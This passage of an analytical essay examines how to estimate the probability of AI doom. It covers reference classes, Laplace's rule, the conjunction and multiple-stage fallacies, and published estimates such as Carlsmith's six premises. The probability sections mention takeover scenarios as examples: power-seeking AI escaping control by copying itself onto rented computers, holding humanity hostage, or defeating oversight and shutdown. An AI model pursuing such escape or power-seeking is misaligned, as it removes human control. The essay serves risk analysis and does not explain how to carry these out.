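Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety also relies on their view that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They expect people to keep control through audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. They also expect companies to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a company would never give important work to a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster.

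In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate the core of the normal-technology view as a causal claim that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI. Many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They note that many readers find this thesis almost tautological, but that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. This is a good reason not to treat how obvious a view seems as evidence for it.

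### Replies to the slow-diffusion argument

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. The group argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve an official prediction tool, but in one survey the group cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. In another survey, AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

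More importantly, AI companies are the first to adopt each new system. They are lightly regulated, employ experts and have a strong incentive to use AI for AI research. If that research produces systems far beyond human ability, the group expects those systems to help overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. The slow redesign of factories would then be a poor guide to the period that matters most. The group also sees no reason why AI ability should stop at the human level, and thinks ordinary security measures would fail against an adversary as skilled as a national intelligence service.

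Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the bottlenecks are external and that better technical design won't remove them. That is plausible for clinical trials, factory building and public trust, but less clear for a system that acts against its operators, which would not need customers to reorganise their businesses. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about human attackers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they note that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI. Their argument that misuse can be contained depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do.

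Slow diffusion is good evidence that jobs and output will change gradually, but much weaker evidence that humans will keep control. The guide says that the economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other.

By July 2026 the thesis had an explicit condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, makes future effects unlike past ones. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but does not worry much about it.

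The original essay describes its forecast as a median outcome and gives no probabilities. A median forecast can leave a lot of room for other outcomes. Someone could give normal technology an 80% chance and a takeover 20%, call normal technology the default, and still have a higher P(doom) than Hubinger's minimum of 10%. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

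Even the future they expect may not be very ordinary. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* notes that Narayanan has described a world in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI.

### Karnofsky's argument that every view is wild

People often dismiss predictions about superintelligence because they sound like science fiction. *All possible views about humanity's future are wild* (Karnofsky, 2021) argues that technologies developed this century could allow civilisation to spread rapidly through an empty galaxy, and so could decide the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years. Holden Karnofsky admits that this sounds suspicious, and that its "wildness" was probably the biggest reason he was sceptical for many years.

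But the cautious alternatives are wild as well. Even if the expansion takes 100,000 years instead of one century, that is only one part in 100,000 of ten billion years, so people alive today would still be among the earliest intelligent beings in the galaxy. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky says that many people would find the slower version plausible and that it is already "pretty wild".

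The dullest view is that humanity never spreads beyond its own neighbourhood in space. Karnofsky thinks this is also a remarkable thing to be confident about. For it to hold over billions of years, either expansion must be impossible, humanity must die out before expanding, or everyone who could expand must choose not to.

The argument works well against the assumption that some view of the long-run future is free of strange implications, but it gives much less support to the claim that anything special will happen soon. Someone who thought each of the 1,000 centuries in 100,000 years equally likely to be the decisive one would give this century a 0.1% chance. Karnofsky needs a second argument to reach a large probability for this century, and he offers one based on economic growth. Growth has sped up over much of history, and it could speed up again if machines could copy or automate what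 people do to drive it. Changes that would otherwise take 100,000 years could then happen in far fewer.

Expansion through the galaxy is also a separate question from doom, because it could go well for humanity and an early extinction could prevent it. A person can accept everything Karnofsky says about wildness and still give doom by 2100 a probability of 1% or 60%.

### Extraordinary claims and the burden of proof

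"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is a popular reply to predictions of this kind. As a statement about probability, it follows from Bayes' rule. Someone who assigns a claim a probability of 0.1% needs evidence that is 999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to reach 50%.

The evidence may still look ordinary. Before a lottery draw, a particular number might have one chance in ten million of winning. If a newspaper that misprints one result in a thousand reports the next day that it won, readers should be about 99.9% sure that it did. A misprint could have produced any of millions of other numbers, so it would be very unlikely to produce this one.

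A claim can also be extraordinary because it is strange or momentous, even if it isn't improbable. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He denies that it rules out AI that transforms the world within a few decades, because he considers that claim less extraordinary than people assume. The slogan can't settle this disagreement, because people can agree on how much evidence a low prior calls for and still disagree about whose prior is right.

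People often use the burden of proof to fill that gap, although it is a rule for making decisions rather than forming beliefs. In a criminal trial, it allocates the risk of a mistaken verdict by requiring the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A juror who is 80% sure that the defendant did it should vote to acquit, but should still be 80% sure.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a rule of this sort for governments. They want stronger justification for a measure if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Someone with a P(doom) of 20% can accept this rule. Conversely, drug regulators make manufacturers prove that a new medicine is safe, but they need not believe that most new medicines are poisonous.

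Some claims about who has the burden of proof are really claims about evidence. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that "AI cannot do X" used to be a reasonable null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until the data count against it, but stopped being one some time ago. Machines have now done many things that sceptics thought they could not, and each success makes it more likely that they will master the next skill too. That is a fair reason to think very capable AI more likely, but capability is only the first of the four requirements for a takeover. These successes don't settle the questions about goals, correction and power.

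### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases in which the frequency of an outcome serves as a starting estimate for a new case. An insurer who knows only a driver's age and postcode can start from the accident rate of similar drivers. People choose very different reference classes for AI doom. The description of The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, presents two: AI might be a new species, or it might be similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that history can serve as a guide.

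The history of technology supports the view that humanity will survive AI. People have feared many past technologies, sometimes with good reason, and none has ended humanity or permanently taken control from it. But those technologies did not pursue goals of their own, so they could not plan around an engineer who tried to shut them down.

The history of more capable species and societies displacing less capable ones supports the doom view. Human expansion contributed to the extinction of many large animals, and societies with better weapons and organisation have conquered many others. These cases involve the gap in capability that worries people about AI, but nobody designed the conquerors to be useful to the people they conquered. Disease also caused many of the deaths in the Americas, so superior capability was only part of the cause there.

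A third class is failed prophecies of extinction, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which the AI Futures Project mentions. These failures are a reason to give less weight to the mere fact that someone predicts human extinction. But they are only weak evidence against a particular argument about AI, which can be sound even though people were wrong about the comet.

The same group prefers the example of Covid-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a debate between "growthers", who extrapolated the rising case numbers, and "base-raters", who assumed that the world would change slowly, as it usually does. The growthers were right. This is one case, chosen after the outcome was known, and the group acknowledges that other alarms proved false. But it shows that a long run of uneventful years can be the wrong reference class when people can already see the process that would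 end it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has no useful reference class. They can still use electricity to forecast the speed of AI adoption, since a reference class can be informative about one question and useless for another. But by their own account, readers cannot derive a low P(doom) from the record of past technologies.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a record into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it will happen in the next one is

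(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Suppose people have introduced 100 major technologies and none has caused doom. The rule gives 1/102 for the next one, or just under 1%.

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance *p* of the event, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the probability of *n* harmless technologies in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaging this over all values of *p* gives 1/(*n* + 1). By the same calculation, the probability of *n* + 1 harmless technologies in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next technology is harmless after *n* harmless ones, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With *n* = 100, this is 101/102, so the chance of doom is 1/102.

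The answer depends heavily on what one counts. The totals in this table are made up for illustration.

| Reference class | Record | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Major technologies | no doom in 100 | 1/102, or 1.0% |
| Technologies as general as electricity | no doom in 20 | 1/22, or 4.5% |
| Dated prophecies of human extinction | none fulfilled in 200 | 1/202, or 0.5% |
| Encounters between a more capable and a less capable species or society | 12 displacements in 20 | 13/22, or 59% |
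| Machines more capable than people at everything | no cases | 1/2, or 50% |

Someone who counted a million separate inventions instead of 100 major technologies would get about one in a million. The last row comes entirely from Laplace's starting assumption, which also implies that the first stone tool had an even chance of destroying humanity. Few people would accept that. A lower starting probability would give a lower answer for any class with a short record and no catastrophes.

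Someone who can't choose between the classes can take a weighted average of their probabilities. Weights of 95% on major technologies and 5% on displacement give about 3.9%, while weights of 80% and 20% give about 12.6%. In both cases, most of the total comes from the displacement class, so the real disagreement is about how closely AI resembles a rival species. Adding more examples of harmless technologies would barely change the result.

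### The missing records of extinction

Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so everyone who looks back over the history of technology belongs to a species that survived, however dangerous the technology was.

For example, suppose that new technologies either never carry a risk of extinction or each have a 2% chance of killing everyone. Under the second hypothesis, the probability of surviving 100 technologies is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Surviving all 100 therefore seems to favor the first hypothesis by about 7.5 to 1, and someone who began with 50% credence in each should drop to about 12% in the second. But if we condition on there being an observer, survival is certain under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 50%.

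Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right. John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of many marksmen, who all miss. The obvious conclusion is that they meant to miss, and it would be odd for the prisoner to find his survival unremarkable just because he couldn't wonder about it if he were dead. By analogy, humanity's survival would be evidence that technology has been fairly safe. Someone who is unsure which calculation applies should treat the record as some evidence of safety, but weaker than 7.5 to 1.

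This problem doesn't affect other parts of the record. If technologies often came close to killing everyone, some of them should have killed a tenth or half of humanity, and the survivors would have written about it. No technology has killed half of humanity. People would also survive to notice a permanent loss of control, so the fact that it hasn't happened counts fully as evidence against that kind of doom.

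By contrast, the problem fully affects the list of failed prophecies, because no prophecy of human extinction that anyone can look up has come true.

### MacAskill and Ord on unusually important times

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a more general reason for a low prior. Humanity might last for a very long time, so before looking at any details, a person should not expect to live in its most influential period. If there will be a million centuries, each equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a prior of one in a million. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise that to only about 0.1%. MacAskill agreed that the present is unusual in many ways, but thought the arguments that it is the most influential time were too weak to overcome such a prior.

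This counts against doom in the near future, since a century in which AI ended humanity or permanently took control would be a strong candidate for the most influential one. But humanity will get those million centuries only if it survives, so anyone who uses that figure to argue that extinction this century is improbable has assumed most of the conclusion.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to MacAskill that the prior should not be uniform. He thinks that when a period has a beginning but no known end, credence should decline with distance from the beginning. For extinction or a permanent takeover, a particular reason is that if it happens early, it cannot happen later.

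Laplace's rule provides a prior of this shape. If each century has the same unknown chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the probability that it comes in century *n* is 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first century, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. After 100 centuries of civilisation without one, the chance for the next century is 1/102. Counting the 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* instead gives about 0.05%, still some 500 times MacAskill's one in a million in the example above. The difference matters once evidence comes in, because a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises one in a million to 0.1% but raises 1/102 to about 91%.

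Ord's approach requires a starting date. Someone who thinks humanity first became able to destroy itself in 1945 could count the 81 years since. By the same rule, the chance of a catastrophe in the next 100 years would be 100/182, or 55%. Counting from the first cities gives about 1%. Choosing between these dates requires deciding which past years had dangers like those of the coming century. For AI, there could be very few such years.

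## Long chains of steps and the multiplication of probabilities

When people can't agree on which past cases resemble AI, they can instead split the question into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and multiply. This relies on the one form of parsimony that is a theorem, the rule behind the razor of silence: A and B together are never more probable than A alone. The exact relation follows from the definition of conditional probability:

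P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that a company builds superintelligence by some date, and a 50% chance that, if it does, the superintelligence escapes human control. The chance of both is 30%. If they add that it escapes by copying itself onto rented computers, and think this 20% likely given the rest, the chance of the whole story is 6%. No probability can exceed 1, so each extra detail lowers the total probability or leaves it unchanged.

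### Why detailed stories persuade

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments in which most people broke this rule. They described an imaginary woman, Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option. This is a mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

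Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. But when Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the mistake.

Professional forecasters did no better. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.

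Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability partly by how coherent a story is. Linda's description fits a feminist better than a bank teller, and a suspension of relations seems more plausible when the invasion gives it a cause. Adding a detail can therefore make a story more convincing while making it less probable.

The same thing can happen with stories about AI. "A misaligned AI hires a laboratory to make a virus, and everyone dies" may be easier to believe than "AI causes human extinction", but it can't be more likely. A listener who had never thought of a way for software to kill people might still reasonably raise their credence in extinction after hearing the story, but their credence in extinction by any means has to stay at least as high as their credence in the story.

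### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in a report released in April 2021. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against human wishes would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or hacking, and that make plans and understand what power would let them do.

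Each percentage in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
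| The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. For example, he went no higher than 65% for the trillion dollars of damage partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and warn people. He gave only 40% to the next premise because a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of ending human power.

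He also wrote that readers should hold the numbers "very lightly". His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and using high-end figures for every premise gave about 40%. He added that the product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He would probably add a percentage point or two for this.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Changing only the two 40% figures in his original estimate to 60% would more than double the result, to 11.6%.

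Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, collected other people's figures for the same argument. The philosopher Christian Tarsney disagreed with him on most of the premises but still got 3.5%, because the differences largely cancelled out. Soares got at least 77%, using three premises instead of six. He gave 85% to the technology arriving, 95% to alignment being hard, and 95% to catastrophe if people then deploy the misaligned systems. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low".

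### The five stages behind the 2.6% estimate

Bentham's Bulldog reached 2.6% by listing five things that could each prevent doom from misaligned AI:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- If it doesn't, better methods of alignment do (70%).
- If those fail too, the systems do something alarming before they are strong enough to win, and people shut them down (60%).
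- If people don't, the systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Doom requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or about 1 in 40. The blogger calls this estimate rosy by the standards of people who have looked into the subject, but still thinks such a chance of losing everything is insane.

Most of the optimism comes from the three middle stages. If the two 70% figures and the 60% were all 50%, the product would be 9%. Few people could say with confidence why 70% is a better estimate than 50% for an alignment method that nobody has invented yet.

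### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, thinks people shouldn't reason this way at all. In 2016 he gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to the practice of listing many stages on the way to an event, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a small number. He found three errors in it:

- People estimate a late stage as the world looks to them now. They should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have already happened, and in that world they would have learned that some of their beliefs were wrong.
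- People forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, so that not every stage on the list has to happen.
- People prefer middling probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% can't get past 11% with ten stages, whatever the event is. A motivated sceptic can simply list more stages.

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate, from the crowded early campaign to the party convention. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints Silver's explanation that he assumed a 50% chance of surviving each stage. This gives a 1.6% chance of surviving all six, which Silver rounded to 2%.

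Trump won the nomination. This alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The forecast's estimates partway through the race are more revealing. By March 2016 Trump had survived four stages and had two left, which at 50% each would have given him a 25% chance. Prediction markets gave him 74%, which requires roughly a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning at the convention. Yudkowsky remarks that these figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone who hadn't seen the market.

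Silver had changed his mind well before then. By January he put Trump's chances at 12 or 13%, according to Morris (2016). *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as writing afterwards that 2% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". So Silver thought a better method would still have rated Trump an underdog.

*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) identifies a contradiction in Silver's method that was visible from the start. All seventeen candidates in the race had to keep attention, survive scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates, so the method would have given each of them about a 2% chance of winning. Those chances add up to only 34%, although one of the candidates was almost certain to win. With no other information, each should have had about a 6% chance, and Trump was also leading in the polls.

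### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman, writing as jefftk in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), answered that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, as a footnote had explained. He had left out alternative routes on purpose. The most obvious one was to revive the frozen body itself instead of scanning the brain, and he gave that a probability of less than 0.1%.

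He conceded part of the criticism, agreeing that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. His first attempt also had so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unspecified reasons, which he fixed in a later version.

Kaufman also described a case where the method works well. Companies estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step. If 20% of visitors look at a product, 10% of those put it in their basket, and half of those pay, then 1% of visitors buy. He said such estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly.

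The reason is probably that the company can count how many of the people who reached the basket went on to pay, so the measured rate is already conditional on the earlier steps. Silver could have done something similar by looking at how past candidates who won early primaries performed later. Nobody can do this for AI takeover, because every conditional probability after the first few is about a world that no one has seen.

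This makes the calculation less reliable, but calling it a "fallacy" is too strong. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if the numbers are right, and someone who refuses to split up the question can make the opposite mistake by overlooking how much has to happen. Carlsmith makes this point in defence of his six premises.

### How a shared cause changes the answer

Failing to condition on earlier steps matters most when several steps depend on the same underlying fact. Suppose doom requires five steps, and someone who considers each step separately would give each a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%.

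Now suppose that aligning AI is either hard or easy, and that nobody knows which. In half of the possible worlds it is hard, and each step towards doom has a 90% chance. In the other half it is easy, and each step has a 10% chance. Each step considered separately still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all five is now

0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = 0.295

or about 30%. The answer is nearly ten times as high, although nobody has changed their mind about any single step.

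| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far | Chance of getting this far if the steps are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 89% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 32.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 90% | 29.5% | 3.1% |

The first step is strong evidence that this is a hard world, because it is nine times as likely in a hard world as in an easy one. By Bayes' rule, the credence in a hard world rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of the next step rises to 82%. After two steps the credence in a hard world is almost 99%, and each further step has close to a 90% chance. Someone who assigned 50% to each of the five steps would be right about the first step but much too low for the other four.

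Dependence between steps can also lower the combined probability. If the failure of one safety method frightens governments into paying for a better one, that failure makes the next method more likely to succeed. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam say that nobody knew how strongly the stages of the Trump race depended on each other, and that this question could completely dominate the result. The same is true of the steps in a forecast about AI.

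### Harms's reply to the 2.6% estimate

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog made all three of the errors Yudkowsky describes. The blogger had anticipated this charge. Harms quotes the defence that each probability was explicitly conditional on the other safeguards failing, and that Trump's case was different because a candidate who had survived three stages would very likely survive the rest.

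Harms answers that saying "this is conditional" doesn't ensure that the number is right. The blogger had also written of taking "the outside view on each step", which means estimating from general experience rather than from the details of the case. Harms applies this to the next century, which humanity survives only if it survives each of the hundred years. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving it sounds reasonable, and might say the same of every other year. Although 99% sounds safe for any one year, the chance of surviving all hundred is then only 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of doom.

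The 2.6% calculation looks vulnerable on this point. It assigns a 70% chance to alignment by ordinary training, and then 70% again to better methods if ordinary training fails. But that failure would be evidence that alignment is hard, and a world where even the better methods fail might also be one where people are bad at noticing danger. If the second 70% and the 60% for a shutdown were both 40%, the probability of doom would be 7.8%, three times the original figure. The blogger could reply that researchers would learn from the first failure and try harder, but 70% would still be right only if this almost exactly offset the evidence that alignment is hard.

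Harms also lists routes to doom that the five stages leave out. Most AI systems might be aligned while a single power-hungry one holds humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone. People might lose their influence gradually as they try to keep up with machines. A human might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity. Bentham's Bulldog deliberately leaves this last danger out of the 2.6% and counts it in the 8% for other ways AI could cause doom. There may also be routes nobody has thought of.

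The charge of choosing middling numbers is harder to assess, because anyone who is unsure about something will give it a middling number. Those numbers would be a problem if the blogger had felt equally unsure about doom as a whole before splitting it into steps, because five middling probabilities multiply to a small one. Harms thinks that, given the blogger's own views, his estimate should be closer to Toby Ord's, which is about 10%.

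Harms also clarified that the 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence covers the whole period up to the very distant future. It includes the possibility of a global ban.

### Soares's claim that ruin is disjunctive

Soares reverses the calculations so far, which all treated doom as the outcome that needs many things to happen. Soares thinks ruin is disjunctive, meaning that it happens if at least one of several things goes wrong. For humanity to survive, the world needs a workable plan for using AI safely, researchers need to solve alignment in time, and the organisation that gets there first has to recognise a real solution and avoid leaking its technology. Each of these has several further requirements, and a failure in almost any of them could be fatal, so Soares calls destroying the world "the default".

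This is also a chain of steps, leading to survival. If survival had ten independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, humanity would have about an 11% chance of surviving. Soares anticipates the objection that this commits the multiple-stage fallacy in favour of doom, and accepts that the requirements are correlated, which makes survival more likely than the product of the separate chances. Solving one problem would be evidence that humanity can solve the others, so a list of problems, however long, cannot reduce the chance of survival below the chance that humanity turns out to be competent.

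For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is highly competent. If it is, each of ten requirements has a 99% chance of being met, and if not, each has a 50% chance. The chance that all ten are met is then 9.1%, nearly all of it from the case where humanity is highly competent. With twenty requirements, the chance would still be 8.2%. Ignoring the shared cause and multiplying the average chance of each requirement would give 0.25% for ten requirements and less than one in 100,000 for twenty.

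So Soares's conclusion depends on his low opinion of humanity's competence rather than on the length of the list. His main evidence is the response to Covid-19, when the US government obstructed private testing. That evidence is relevant, but humanity also developed effective vaccines within a year. Soares says his whole argument would collapse if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else.

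Soares also admits that some of the requirements can substitute for each other. For example, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. A commenter, titotal, pointed out that the list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the essay, defended the assumption, arguing that human reasoning is poor compared with what is possible. He noted that a program surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after only about 72 hours of practice against itself. This is an argument for giving the step a high probability, but readers can't tell how high unless the list includes it.

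### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start from survival, but they treat it as the disjunctive outcome, because any one of the four layers of protection they describe would be enough for humanity to survive. The first is a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. The second is a cultural plateau, in which a ban on research stops it. The other two, alignment and oversight, protect humanity if extremely powerful AI does exist.

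They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Humanity is destroyed only if the holes line up and all four layers fail. They calculate the chance of this by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the layers before it have failed. They do this for several imaginary people. The figures for the four layers are each layer's chance of working.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
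|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The paper wrongly describes the strong optimist as thinking survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That factor applies to destruction, to which the pessimist gives a 65.61% chance and the optimist 0.01%. Their chances of survival are 34.39% and 99.99%, which differ by a factor of only 2.9. Both factors correctly describe the same disagreement, so a claim that two people differ by a factor of thousands is unclear unless it specifies the outcome.

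Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who assigns the two plateaus a combined probability of at most 80% needs more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work if AI becomes extremely powerful to keep the chance of destruction below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues regard this as quite a strong attitude. But many people would find 80% and 75% easy to accept, and someone who assigns 80% to the plateaus and 90% to alignment or oversight gets a 2% chance of destruction. The calculation is more useful for getting optimists to say which layer they rely on than for proving that the risk is at least 5%.

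Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight rests partly on the claim that small risks can accumulate over the few thousand years they consider. A yearly risk of 0.1%, independent each year, would leave only a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years. But an oversight system that had worked for 500 years would probably be a good one, and its risk in the next year would be lower than anyone could have assumed at the start. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the risks accumulate only if they are not perfectly correlated. They also think that AI will keep growing more powerful and creating new dangers, so a good record might be weak evidence of future safety.

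Bentham's Bulldog used almost the same structure as Cappelen and colleagues but was more confident in alignment. Soares has a different structure, because he thinks each layer has many requirements of its own. For example, oversight might work only if people detect the danger, act on it and do so everywhere. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before, oversight has a 51% chance of working. A complete calculation would need to include both the layers and the requirements within each one.

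### The reverse fallacy

A long list of alternatives can make an event look too likely, just as a long list of steps can make it look too unlikely. Suppose someone lists twenty ways in which AI could cause doom and gives each a modest 5% chance. If the twenty are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If each chance should have been 0.5%, the total is under 10%. Most people have no feeling for the difference between 5% and 0.5%, so they can easily make this mistake without noticing.

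Experimental evidence suggests that people overestimate alternatives when they are listed separately. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had natural causes. Other students estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

Shared causes can also lower the chance that at least one of several events happens. In the example of the hard and easy worlds, suppose the five events are separate ways for AI to cause doom, each with a 50% chance overall. If they were independent, at least one would happen 97% of the time. With the shared cause, the figure is 70%, because in most of the easy worlds none of them happens. If all twenty ways to doom require somebody to build superintelligence by 2050, and there is a 30% chance of that, the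 chance that at least one happens can't exceed 30%, however many there are.

This fallacy is harder to catch because people seldom write the numbers down. They say there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to conclude that doom is likely. An optimist who says that humanity has many chances to save itself makes the same mistake.

### Checking a calculation

A few simple checks can catch most of these mistakes.

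One approach is to count futures instead of multiplying percentages. On Bentham's Bulldog's figures, 900 of 1,000 possible futures contain superintelligent agents. Ordinary training fails in 270 of those, and better methods also fail in 81 of the 270. People don't shut the systems down in 32 of the 81, and 26 of those 32 end in doom. A reader will then naturally ask what the 81 futures are like, and whether people who had failed twice to align AI would really stop it in 49 of them.

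Another check is to replace every estimate with 50% and see how much the answer changes. If it changes little, the number of steps may have influenced the result more than anything the forecaster knew about them. Five steps at 50% give 3.1%, close to the blogger's 2.6%. Six give 1.6%, compared with Carlsmith's 5.1%.

The forecaster can also merge some of the steps. Carlsmith did this in an appendix, where three premises at 65%, 35% and 20% gave about 5% again. He admits that he deliberately made his figures consistent, so the agreement is only weak support. A better test would be to ask someone who has never seen the six-premise version.

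It also helps to estimate the probability of the opposite outcome in the same way. Someone who gives doom a 3% chance because it requires five uncertain steps might give survival 3% for the same reason. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so at least one of the lists must leave out routes to its outcome or use probabilities that aren't properly conditioned on the earlier steps.

Finally, a reader can look for a cause that several steps share, such as how hard alignment is or how competent governments are, calculate the probability separately for each possibility, and then average the results. If the answer is 59% when alignment is hard and almost zero when it is easy, the reader will learn more by investigating how hard alignment is than by adjusting any single step.

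## Simplicity in extrapolating AI progress

Every chain in the previous section depends on people building very capable AI. Researchers have been measuring progress towards that step for years, so here we can apply Occam's razor to data.

Infinitely many curves pass close to any set of past measurements of AI progress, and they lead to different predictions. A forecaster has to favor some of them, and usually favors the simple ones.

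### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task, not the time the AI spends on it.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. In a 3-second task, the person picks out which of four files is a shell script. In an 8-hour one, they make a program for testing financial trades run much faster. Kwa and colleagues ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted this curve to its results:

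*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

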